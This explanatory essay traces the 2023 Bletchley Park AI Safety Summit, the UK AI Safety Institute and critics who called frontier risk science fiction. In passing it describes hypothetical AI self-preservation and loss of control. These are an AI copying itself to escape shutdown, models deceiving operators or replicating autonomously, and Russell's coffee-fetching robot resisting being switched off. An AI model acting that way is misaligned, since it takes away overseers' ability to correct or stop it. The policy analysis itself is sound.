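# The charge that Britain's frontier AI agenda was science fiction, 2023–2026

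## What the UK set up, and what "frontier risk" meant

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, the first major international one on AI safety. The organisers focused on the risks that the most capable AI systems might help people plan biological or cyber attacks, or that humans might lose control of the systems. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was by then a senior executive at Meta, thought these worries were speculative. More than 100 civil-society groups and various commentators complained that ministers were neglecting harms that AI was already causing. "Science fiction" became shorthand for these criticisms, though not every critic used the phrase.

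The argument continued after the government that held the summit left office. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute, which ministers had launched on the summit's second day, became the AI Security Institute. In 2024 Labour promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but it had not reached Parliament by early December 2026. Whether the critics contributed to either outcome depends partly on what the government set out to do in 2023 and exactly what the critics denied.

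### The terms

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined frontier AI in its introduction as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The large language models behind ChatGPT qualified in autumn 2023, but a model of the same ability released three years later would not, because the most advanced models would have improved. The definition also leaves out most software that does a single job, such as a program that scores welfare claims for fraud, however much damage it does. Officials called such software narrow AI and included it in the summit's scope only where it might have dangerous capabilities.

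Extreme risks are risks of mass harm from frontier AI. One is that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it, for example because it has copied itself to other computers to escape a shutdown.

Existential risk, the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse, is the most severe of the extreme risks and much the hardest to bring about. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) that to cause such an outcome, AI systems would have to outpace every attempt to contain them, gain control over critical systems and prevent people from switching them off. An AI-assisted attack that closed a country's hospitals for a month would be catastrophic but far short of existential.

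Present harms are the damage AI already does, through biased decisions, surveillance, job loss, deepfakes and disinformation. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave the example of an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She was speaking at the American embassy on the summit's first day. Michael Frank quoted the example in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

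### From a taskforce to Bletchley Park

The UK government funded an AI taskforce before it focused on frontier risk. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses.) Safety was part of the plan, but in the government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers emphasised growth, adoption in public services and "sovereign" national capability.

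By September the emphasis had moved to the risks from more capable AI systems. Ian Hogarth, the technology entrepreneur whom Sunak had put in charge, renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce and explained why in its first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). He argued that a system approaching human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and that one better at modelling biology could increase biological threats. He wanted a neutral party to test for these risks so that companies would not be left to assess their own systems. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had one frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later, he said his team had more than 50 years of collective experience.

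Two details of that report matter for the later argument over the institute's name. Before the summit, Hogarth's advisory board already included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. He had also recruited two people from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to design social evaluations of frontier models.

The summit ran on 1 and 2 November. Officials chose to focus on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. They named misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation as wider risks, and said that these were "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway" and by each country's domestic work. The programme for the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) was a little broader, with four roundtables on risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and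 the integration of frontier AI into society. The last of these covered elections, bias, crime and global inequality. Four more roundtables asked what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Present harms therefore had one of the four risk roundtables, and only insofar as frontier models caused them, so the agenda did not cover the welfare-scoring program.

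Campaigners complained that the organisers had shut them out, which was true of most of them, though a few prominent groups were invited. The guest list for the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) included 27 foreign governments, China's among them, about 40 companies and industry bodies, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to Tencent and Palantir, and 46 universities, academies, research institutes and civil-society groups. Some of these groups, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, worked mainly on extreme risks. Others, including the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, were known for work on bias and accountability. No trade union was on the list, and lawyers at Allen & Overy noted in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* that there were no regulators either. According to CSIS, most of the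 civil-society organisations in town for the summit met separately at the British Library.

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants disagreed about which risks to put first. The roundtable chairs' summaries of the first day, published in the government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), give the conclusions of each group. The group on loss of control concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk", but added that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future models. The group on society concluded that known frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

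On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states would help test the next generation of models before release, with the companies taking part voluntarily. The participating countries also backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize.

### The Bletchley Declaration

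On the first day of the summit, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. Both sides of the later dispute can find support in the order of the declaration's paragraphs.

The signatories began with AI already in use in housing, employment, justice and health, and listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the matters that needed attention. They called all of these "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". They then turned to the frontier, where they saw "particular safety risks" from deliberate misuse or failures of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The text's strongest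 warning is of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and it does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

The countries' actual commitments were modest and concerned frontier AI. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, to develop their own risk-based policies while accepting that these might differ, and to keep meeting. They created no duties for companies and no enforcement body. A campaigner could fairly object that the signatories affirmed the urgency of present harms but set out no programme of work to address them.

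### The institute's remit

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech on 26 October 2023, and the government launched it on 2 November. It grew out of Hogarth's taskforce and took over its testing and research. The taskforce's other work, on new uses for AI in the public sector and on national capability, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Early evaluations, it was thought, would "likely" cover four areas:

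1. Dual-use capabilities, meaning help for malicious people with cyber crime, biology, chemistry, weapons or large disinformation campaigns.
2. Societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy harms, "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination".
3. System safety and security, or how well a model's safeguards hold up against people trying to break them.
4. Loss of control, including a model's ability to "deceive human operators, autonomously replicate, or adapt to human attempts to intervene".

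The UK government's press release of the same day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gives a better-known summary of this range. In it, officials promised that the institute would study the whole range of dangers. They put bias and misinformation, which they called social harms, at one end, and a complete loss of human control over AI, which they considered extreme but very unlikely, at the other. The later change of name has to be judged against both documents. Bias was in the remit from the first day, as one of four evaluation areas. But "likely" is a weak word, the paper left the institute free to adjust its activities, and the government gave no figure for how much effort each area would get.

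The institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It depended on companies to give its staff access to their systems.

The founding paper's glossary defines AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms of any kind from AI, including social and economic ones. It defines AI security narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft or disruption. That definition covers neither a biased model nor a model that helps somebody build a weapon. Reading the institute's 2025 name through the 2023 glossary therefore gives the odd result that it had given up most of its work on extreme risks along with its work on bias.

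### Five claims inside one label

Donelan seems to have expected the jibe. In her foreword to the founding paper she admitted that some of the risks were "contentious and polarising", and then quoted I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The trouble is that a person who calls a risk science fiction may mean any of several things:

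1. The risk is improbable.
2. It is distant, so policy can wait.
3. Nobody can test for it, so policy has nothing to go on.
4. Talk of it displaces present harms, by drawing attention, money or law away from them.
5. Talk of it serves the companies that build the models.

The claims about probability, distance and testing are about the risk itself, and together they make up the science-fiction charge, whether or not the critic uses the phrase. The displacement claim is about how governments spend their time and money, and the claim about companies is about who gains.

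How likely a risk is and how soon it might arrive are separate questions. A terrorist getting real help from a chatbot next year may be very unlikely, but that is a near-term risk. The Bletchley roundtable on misuse thought that models of GPT-4's level already made attacks "slightly easier" for people with less skill. Someone else could be nearly certain that AI will escape human control but not expect it until 2070. In 2023 the Government Office for Science found a wide range of expert views on both questions. Many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely. Their estimates of when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, might arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said never.

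People can believe that a danger lies in the future without opposing work on it. Clegg welcomed the institute in the government's press release, where he spoke of assessing both current challenges and "potential risks from technology that does not yet exist".

The claim about testing concerns method, so a person can make it without putting any probability on the risk. Someone who thinks the danger is large and close can also make it, and will find the lack of a decent test frightening. Officials conceded much of the point before the summit. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* described safety testing as "ad-hoc, with no established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practices". Officials took this as a reason to build an institute that could do better, but a sceptic could conclude from the same sentence that ministers should not base policy on a risk they cannot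 measure.

The displacement charge doesn't depend on any view about the future. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a group that tracks automated decisions, opened *AI Safety Summit* with HAL, the computer that refuses its crew's orders in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is science fiction, he wrote, but many groups are already powerless against computers' decisions in welfare payments, credit scores and police reports. Proof that loss of control was likely would not change those people's situation. A person can also consistently find the idea of an AI takeover absurd and see no displacement, if some other public body with its own budget is dealing with bias.

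The Government Office for Science wrote in an official paper that many of the experts who forecast the imminent arrival of general intelligence had a commercial interest in it, and that firms' need for investment was "highly likely to influence" what industry figures said. That is a good reason to discount their testimony, but it does not make the risk unreal. A critic might well believe that loss of control is a serious danger and also suspect large firms of using it to win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

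These claims also need different kinds of evidence. Results from testing models help in judging whether a risk is improbable, distant or untestable. They don't help in judging displacement, which requires looking at budgets, staff and legislation, and they are little evidence of anyone's motives.

### Dates

- 24 April 2023: Sunak and Donelan announce the Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 7 September 2023: The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
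- 26 October 2023: Sunak gives his speech on AI and announces the AI Safety Institute.
- 1–2 November 2023: The summit meets at Bletchley Park; 28 countries and the EU agree the Declaration.
- 2 November 2023: The government launches the AI Safety Institute.
- 2024: Labour promises a law on developers of the most powerful AI models.
- February 2025: The institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
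- Early December 2026: The frontier bill has still not come before Parliament.

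## Nick Clegg and Meta: speculative predictions and moral panics

Nick Clegg joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2018, three years after he stopped being deputy prime minister. He was its president of global affairs by the time of the Bletchley summit, which he attended with Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had shared a Turing Award with Bengio. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary on the summit from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes Meta as pressing the optimists' view there "in force" through the two men.

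Their arguments differed, though. Clegg mostly said that extreme risks were distant and that talk of them drew attention away from present harms. LeCun thought loss of control was unlikely and suspected rival companies of profiting from the fear of it.

### Clegg's case in summit week

As the summit opened, Clegg called it a "worthwhile endeavour" on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. He did not want "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" about AI to crowd out "proximate challenges", according to Forrest's (2023) *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns*.

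At an event in London, Clegg was more combative. He recalled the "moral panic" over video games in the 1980s and said there had been others about radio, the bicycle and the internet. He said critics of AI were now holding a "Dutch auction", each trying to outdo the last with a more outlandish disaster. He added that people had predicted a decade earlier that automation would have put every truck driver out of work by now, yet to his knowledge the United States was short of drivers. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reports these remarks and repeats the claim about a shortage without checking it.

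Together, these points make a reasonable case. People tend to overreact to new technology, and recent forecasts about AI had been badly wrong. The models of 2023 were also weak. In July Clegg had told the BBC that they were "quite stupid" and fell "far short" of the level at which they might develop autonomy. Ministers have limited time, and working on dangers that may never arrive leaves them less of it for those already here. Clegg's case doesn't depend on extreme risks being impossible, and in 2024 he allowed that the "distant apocalypse" might happen.

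In a talk published by Chatham House as *Can Democracy Survive the Pace of Technology?*, Clegg also recalled telling Sunak that two days of frightening coverage from Bletchley would leave an ordinary voter, whom he called Mrs Miggins, more worried about AI than before. He feared this would make Britain slow to adopt AI in medical diagnosis, teaching and public services, where he thought the country had most to gain.

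Clegg did not call the risks "science fiction" in these reports. His language got harsher with time. The Irish Times' *Meta's Nick Clegg warns European regulation of AI threatens innovation* (2024) quotes him on "largely nonsensical fears" and a "breathless, dystopian" debate. At Chatham House, he came closest to the phrase when he complained about tabloid pictures of scary robots with red eyes.

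Clegg was less consistent about institutions. DailyAI (2023) quotes him warning governments against "hand-waving new institutions" and restrictions set up before the technology had emerged. That same week he welcomed the AI Safety Institute, whose founders wanted to test for dangers before they appeared. He could defend both positions because the institute had no power to restrict anyone, but his warning looks aimed at bodies like it.

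### What he wanted instead

Clegg told the BBC that governments should regulate AI's "use cases" and not micromanage the technology "through the statute book". Under such an approach, the law would apply to a lender that scores applicants with AI, or a campaign that fakes an opponent's voice, but not to the models they used. Meta ran its own platforms on a similar principle. Clegg said at Chatham House that its misinformation rules were "technologically agnostic", so they applied equally to false posts written by people and by machines.

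Clegg complained in City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can’t be kept in the ‘clammy hands’ of Big Tech* that regulators were using a model's size as a "crude rule of thumb" for how much its developer should disclose, when a smaller model tuned for a particular purpose might deserve more scrutiny. This is a good argument against regulating by size, and it also applies to Britain's focus on frontier AI, because the most capable model is not always the one that does the most harm.

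His other proposals concerned synthetic media and elections. On 31 October he posted that he hoped the summit would work on the "transparency and detectability" of AI-generated content. One way to make such content detectable is a watermark, a signal hidden in an image or recording that software can pick up. He also wanted companies and governments to cooperate "right now" on the elections due in 2024. The concern about elections was a forecast too, and he later said at Chatham House that AI had so far had strikingly little effect on that year's votes.

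Rules on use work when the law can find and deter the user, as it can with a lender that has an address and a reputation to protect. Someone who wants to make a pathogen is already breaking the law, and another offence is unlikely to stop them. To intervene earlier, a government has to examine the model itself or make its developer do so. Loss of control may involve no culpable user. Clegg's preference for regulating uses therefore makes sense if extreme risks are remote, but it is not a reason to think that they are.

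### LeCun's technical argument

LeCun did make the science-fiction charge. He told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that fears of AI wiping out humanity were "preposterous" and that films such as *The Terminator* had conditioned people to believe in them, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023).

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said debate about existential risk was "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could rival a cat "in terms of learning capabilities". He also compared regulating AI now to regulating aviation before modern aeroplanes existed, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*.

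The other part of LeCun's argument, which he had been making for years, concerned motive. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argued that animals have an instinct to survive, and in some species to dominate, because they evolved under competition. AI did not evolve, so it has no such instinct unless somebody builds one in. People imagine that a clever machine would want power because clever animals often do.

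The point about ability was widely accepted as a description of 2023, and the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control took much the same view of current models. But whether the debate was premature depends on both how far off the danger is and how long it takes to prepare. If good tests need five years to develop and capable systems arrive in four, a government that waits for AI to match a cat before it starts will be too late. The comparison with a cat is also a poor way to judge the risk of misuse. Cats learn how the physical world works from very little experience, and language models don't, but a program could find a flaw in a hospital's software without that skill.

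The comparison with aviation has a similar weakness. Regulators learned to make flying safe largely by investigating crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. That method suits a technology whose failures start small, and LeCun's opponents doubt that a loss of control over AI would start small. Britain also hadn't regulated anything at Bletchley. LeCun's complaint better fitted Joe Biden's executive order of the same week, which placed obligations on AI companies.

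The usual reply on motive comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. It needs only a goal and enough understanding to see what would stop it reaching that goal, not a survival instinct. LeCun may still be right that engineers can design around this, but the fact that AI did not evolve does not settle whether it would resist being switched off. Researchers can test how real systems behave when somebody tries to shut them down.

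### What a history of panics can show

A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the threat. A list of moral panics therefore contains only excessive alarms, and anyone estimating how often alarms are excessive also has to count the justified ones.

Two items on Clegg's list, radio and the internet, are doubtful. Radio did become a tool for fascist propaganda, as he himself said in a later interview, and in 1994 a Rwandan station urged its listeners to kill Tutsis. He told the Chatham House audience that Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and the integrity of its platforms and had spent around $20 billion on it in recent years, which suggests the internet's problems were real. Caroline Hyde of Bloomberg, interviewing him in Concordia's *A Conversation with Sir Nick Clegg, President of Global Affairs of Meta*, said regulation had not been there "in time for the era of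 social media".

Some warnings that sounded fanciful were right. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in aerosol cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

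These differ from the scare about bicycles because somebody could explain, step by step, how the harm would come about. Wells is a partial exception, since he had little more than a hunch and some popular science. By that standard the warnings of 2023 deserved a hearing, because several came from people who had built the technology. But experts in AI have a poor record on dates. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. His mistake supports Clegg's case better than the bicycle scare does, because Hinton later became the best-known scientist to warn of extinction.

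The prediction about truck drivers, like the one about radiologists, was badly wrong about the date but not about the direction. When Clegg spoke, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. The example is evidence that AI predictions tend to give dates that are too early, which supports the claim that a risk is distant much better than the claim that it is improbable.

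Even if Clegg is right that most alarms are false, it may still make sense to pay for a check. If a government spends £100 million on testing models to help prevent a disaster that would cost £100 billion, the money is well spent if it cuts the chance of disaster by at least one in a thousand. Clegg's "Dutch auction" objection is that anyone can win this argument by imagining a bigger disaster, so a government that budgets this way will end up paying for the most lurid story. A government can avoid this by asking for a particular capability that would make the harm possible and a test that could show a model lacks it. Clegg's history of panics can't be used to predict how a model would do on such a test.

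### Meta's interest in open models

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a large language model that anyone could download and run. Supporters said this prevented a few companies from controlling the technology, and critics feared that criminals would get hold of it. Any law that held developers responsible for what people did with their models would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI, which kept its models on its own servers and could cut off a customer.

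Clegg was frank at Chatham House about why Meta could afford to give its models away. Other companies charged for access to recover what they had spent. Meta was investing about $40 billion that year in data capacity for AI, by his rough figure, but it made its money from advertising. He also argued on principle that a handful of Californian companies should not own the infrastructure of the future internet, and that a country like Britain, unable to build such models itself, could take an open one and keep its data at home.

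LeCun went further and accused the other side of bad faith. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI and Google DeepMind's AI optimism is overblown*, he warned of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to keep competitors out. DailyAI reported that on the eve of the summit he posted that at least one big company was releasing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, also suggested that large companies would find it convenient not to compete with open models. Hinton replied that Ng's theory did not fit his own decision to leave Google to speak freely about the danger. During the summit, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out that some challengers to the biggest companies were also asking governments to intervene.

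These accusations don't settle who was right. Meta stood to gain if governments believed the risks were remote, and on Ng's theory its rivals stood to gain if governments believed they were close. Those views contradict each other, so the money behind them can't be a reason to reject both. A speaker's interest matters most when the speaker is asking to be trusted. Few listeners could check Clegg's assurance that the models were "quite stupid", so it was fair to discount it, but anyone can look up the history of the fear of bicycles. LeCun published his argument about instincts in 2019, years before Meta had Llama models to protect, although he already worked there.

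Meta's interest may show more in what the two men neglected. Both argued mainly about whether machines would develop wills of their own, while the stronger objection to open models was that people could misuse them. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards with a little further training. Clegg replied that encryption and cybersecurity rely on open software, in which many people can find faults, and that Meta had hackers in Las Vegas test Llama for the same purpose. Openness does help people find faults, but fixing them is harder in a model than in ordinary software. Companies install security patches to protect themselves, whereas someone who wants a model's help with an attack has good reason to keep the old version.

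### Since Meta

Clegg left Meta in January 2025 and published *How to Save the Internet* later that year. In an interview with Thought Economics he again cited bicycles, video games and radio as subjects of past moral panics, and added television advertising. He said AI was powerful but "still more flawed and limited than people think", and called it nonsense to say that it was bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Semafor's *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg* quotes a *Telegraph* reviewer who mocked the book for its reassurance on this and much else.

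His proposals have changed more. He now thinks that a universal watermark for AI-generated content is "not going to happen", because there will be too much such content, and would rather mark what is authentic. He called the view in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration that all regulation holds back innovation "ludicrous". He also wants the United States, India and Europe to agree guardrails that could cover how companies train foundation models, and wants regulators to make those companies more open about their training. These measures would regulate the technology as well as its uses, which goes beyond what he told the BBC in 2023 but falls well short of compulsory testing for extreme risks.

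Clegg also has new commercial interests in AI. The New Statesman reported that in 2026 he joined the advisory board of Efekta, which sells an AI teaching platform, and became a director of Nscale, an AI infrastructure company. That year he told City AM, in *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*, that nobody in their right mind would train a large foundation model in Britain, and that nobody did. If he is right, a British law on the developers of such models would apply almost entirely to companies that train them abroad.

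## Campaigners and commentators: present harms first

On Monday 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. They shared Clegg's complaint that speculation about the future was distracting from existing problems but, unlike him, counted the big technology companies among those problems.

Other critics went further and called the risks themselves science fiction. Like the campaigners, they talked about speculation and wanted ministers to put present harms first. But the campaigners mostly objected to the guest list and the agenda, while the commentators who said "sci-fi" thought some of the risks did not deserve a minister's time at all, which is a stronger claim and needs more support.

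### The open letter

Three organisations coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online. The TUC published the text with a partial list of signatories, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Consumers International and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

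The fuller list of signatories in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* includes two people who had advised the government. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired its AI Council. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of an official advisory board on data ethics, which ministers quietly disbanded that September. Some signatories were clearly familiar with the technology and with Whitehall. The International Trade Union Confederation also signed, on behalf of unions with 191 million members, but most of those members had probably not heard of the summit, so the figure is not a guide to public opinion.

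One of their two complaints was about exclusion. They called the summit "a closed door event" that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and Kate Bell of the TUC objected to "tech bros and politicians" shaping the future of AI by themselves. The signatories described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited", and one of them, the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, had a place at Bletchley.

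The signatories' other complaint was that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about the remote existential risks of frontier AI. They contrasted these risks with the harm to people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm, or whom lenders profile unfairly by identity or postcode. They also cited biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and large technology companies squeezing out artists and small businesses.

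Most of these examples involve narrow AI, which the organisers had largely left out. Only the complaint about artists clearly concerns the kind of model the summit was discussing. The signatories therefore disagreed with the government mainly about what a summit on AI safety should cover, and hardly at all about what frontier models could do. An official could have agreed with them about predictive policing and still thought the summit was the wrong place to discuss it.

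They asked for a wide range of experts, and the communities most exposed to harm, to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not name a law, a regulator or a budget, and they did not ask ministers to stop working on extreme risks. They wrote that dealing with today's problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

Of the five claims in the first section, the letter relies on displacement and the interests of companies. The word "remote" adds a claim about distance, but the signatories did not argue for it, and most of their case holds without it. Their case does assume that the extreme risks are less than urgent, because whether a summit is "overly" focused on something depends on how much focus it deserves. A reader who thought loss of control was five years away could agree with the letter about the guest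 list and still reject its complaint about priorities.

Connected by Data also tried to show what a wider conversation would look like. According to its *Data Policy Digest*, its People's Panel on AI brought 11 members of the public to the events alongside the summit, and by the end of the week they had agreed seven recommendations. The exercise was small, but it does answer the objection that nobody knew how to include the public.

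### Harm from crude software

In his speech of 26 October, Sunak praised AI tools that could "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". Damini Satija, who ran a lab on algorithmic accountability at Amnesty International, said in an Amnesty statement that the Department for Work and Pensions had already used such technology in a way that unfairly singled out disabled people. She also cited a system the Dutch tax authorities used to look for fraudulent childcare claims. Amnesty's research in 2021 had found it discriminatory, and the people it affected were still waiting for redress.

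Nicole Wheeler, a Birmingham researcher who works on AI and biological risk, made the same objection to Sunak's example. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, she said that an algorithm in Michigan had falsely accused more than 30,000 people of benefit fraud between 2013 and 2015, and that one in Australia had accused around 400,000. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, did little more than average a claimant's yearly income across fortnights and compare the result with what they had reported for each one.

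This is the campaigners' best evidence, because the software that caused harm on that scale was not advanced, and officials who examined only the most capable models would have missed it. The harm also came from governments. Satija argued that states adopt these systems as "technical fixes" for social problems when they are often trying to cut costs. Abby Burke, in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, said British public bodies were already exposing people to error and bias "on a massive scale". A summit on frontier models allowed ministers to discuss the dangers of other people's systems without addressing their own.

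Satija called talk of existential threats "speculative" without giving a reason, and for her purposes she didn't need one.

Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch had used HAL, the disobedient computer in *2001*, to describe how powerless people already are against automated decisions. His *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* extended the point to workers in Kenya who labelled toxic text for ChatGPT for between $1.32 and $2 an hour, and to residents of Quilicura in Chile, where a Google data centre threatened to worsen the effects of drought. Marsh did not mock the film's premise, and he accepted that governments should pay attention to national security risks "even if speculative".

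Marsh argued that catastrophic risks already had well-funded organisations behind them and made good stories for journalists, so ministers should counterbalance this by giving their attention to people with neither money nor publicity. Donelan had defended the summit on similar grounds, saying that nobody had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". They may both have been right. By 2023 think tanks and research institutes had been writing about AI catastrophe for years, but hardly any government had the staff to test a model for dangerous abilities. Marsh's argument shows that the subject didn't need more publicity, but it may still have needed civil servants.

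### Harris and the word "existential"

In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Kamala Harris (2023) questioned what counts as an existential threat. She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, which she said were "without question" profound threats that demanded global action. She then described a man who loses his healthcare plan, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a public that cannot tell fact from fiction. In each case she asked whether that was not existential for the people concerned, or for democracy.

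Harris's point was about whose losses count, though losing a healthcare plan is not literally extinction. People who rank dangers by size can forget that a small-scale harm may ruin one person's life, and officials who call such harms "wider risks" may forget this too. Her use of "existential" is less useful for setting priorities, because if every grave harm is existential, the word no longer helps a minister choose between them. She had also stretched the word for large-scale harms, by applying it to biological weapons that might endanger millions of lives.

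Kamala Harris, one of Sunak's most senior guests, agreed with him about the dangers of frontier AI but in effect took the campaigners' side on scope. She did not make the science-fiction charge or any of the five claims. She said that "additional threats" also needed action and proposed that AI safety should mean the "full spectrum" of risk. Biden had signed an executive order that week covering both the risks that concerned Sunak and these additional threats. In her speech, Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute and an initial $200 million from ten philanthropies for work on matters such as workers' rights and discrimination. According to Connected by Data, Politico noted that her remarks echoed the concerns of civil-society groups.

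### The campaigners inside

Some of the critics who attended the Bletchley summit published their own statement on its first day. Signatories of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works largely on extreme risks. They called themselves "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected.

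Their demands were much more specific than those in the open letter. They wanted governments to enforce the laws that already applied to AI and to pass new ones requiring independent testing at every stage of development and deployment. They wanted people to have a way to seek redress, and regulators to have the power to punish companies. They also asked that any new institute be independent of industry and study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory.

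They developed the letter's remark about foundations into an argument that without the institutions and powers to deal with today's harms, society would be unprepared for tomorrow's. This is right about some legal powers. A law that lets officials inspect a company's model, or makes the company liable for damage, would be useful against both biased and dangerous models. The argument is weaker for testing, because checking a credit-scoring program for racial bias doesn't teach anyone how to find out whether a chatbot could help make a pathogen. It also depends on writing the laws broadly enough to cover frontier developers, since Parliament could regulate automated hiring very well without gaining any power over OpenAI.

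### "Sci-fi" from the right and the left

Writing on ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative activists, Sarah Kuszynski accused the summit's organisers of dropping real-world concerns for "sci-fi narratives" and called their emphasis on existential risk "a waste of time". She argued that AI was "nowhere near human-level intelligence" and that the systems that might threaten humanity were hard to evaluate, so policymakers should leave them to philosophers.

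Kuszynski's argument depends on the extreme risks being far off, but she did not think that all of them were. She wrote that people were already misusing AI for cyberattacks and might use it to create biological weapons. She cited a report by the American think tank RAND that language models could help in planning a biological attack, and a warning from the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic that this could happen within two years. She therefore accepted the danger of misuse, which was half of the agenda she called a waste of time. Her charge holds at most against the other half, loss of control.

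The harms she emphasised were partly forecasts too. She quoted a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could put 300 million jobs at risk, then compared AI to the motor car, which destroyed the carriage trade but created far more work than it ended. If the comparison is sound, mass unemployment is a poor reason to redirect a summit. She wanted Britain to use Bletchley to advertise its approach to regulation, in which existing regulators apply a shared set of principles in their own sectors.

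Kevin Crane used the same label from the other end of politics. On the socialist site Counterfire, before the summit, he described Sunak's statements about AI as a mixture of company press releases and "science-fiction doom-mongering". He thought that AI was a bubble and that language models might not improve much further, partly because they were training on text that other models had written. But models kept improving quickly for the next three years. He also thought the risk of "self-aware machines" was very unlikely, but loss of control does not require self-awareness.

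Crane took the threat to jobs seriously and did not trust ministers to deal with it. He pointed out that Hollywood's writers had just won protection against AI by striking, and said British workers would be deluded to expect as much from a government that had tried to restrict strikes. He also noted that neither the government's list of dangers nor Kuszynski's included the electricity and water that AI consumes, at a time when Sunak was weakening Britain's climate policies.

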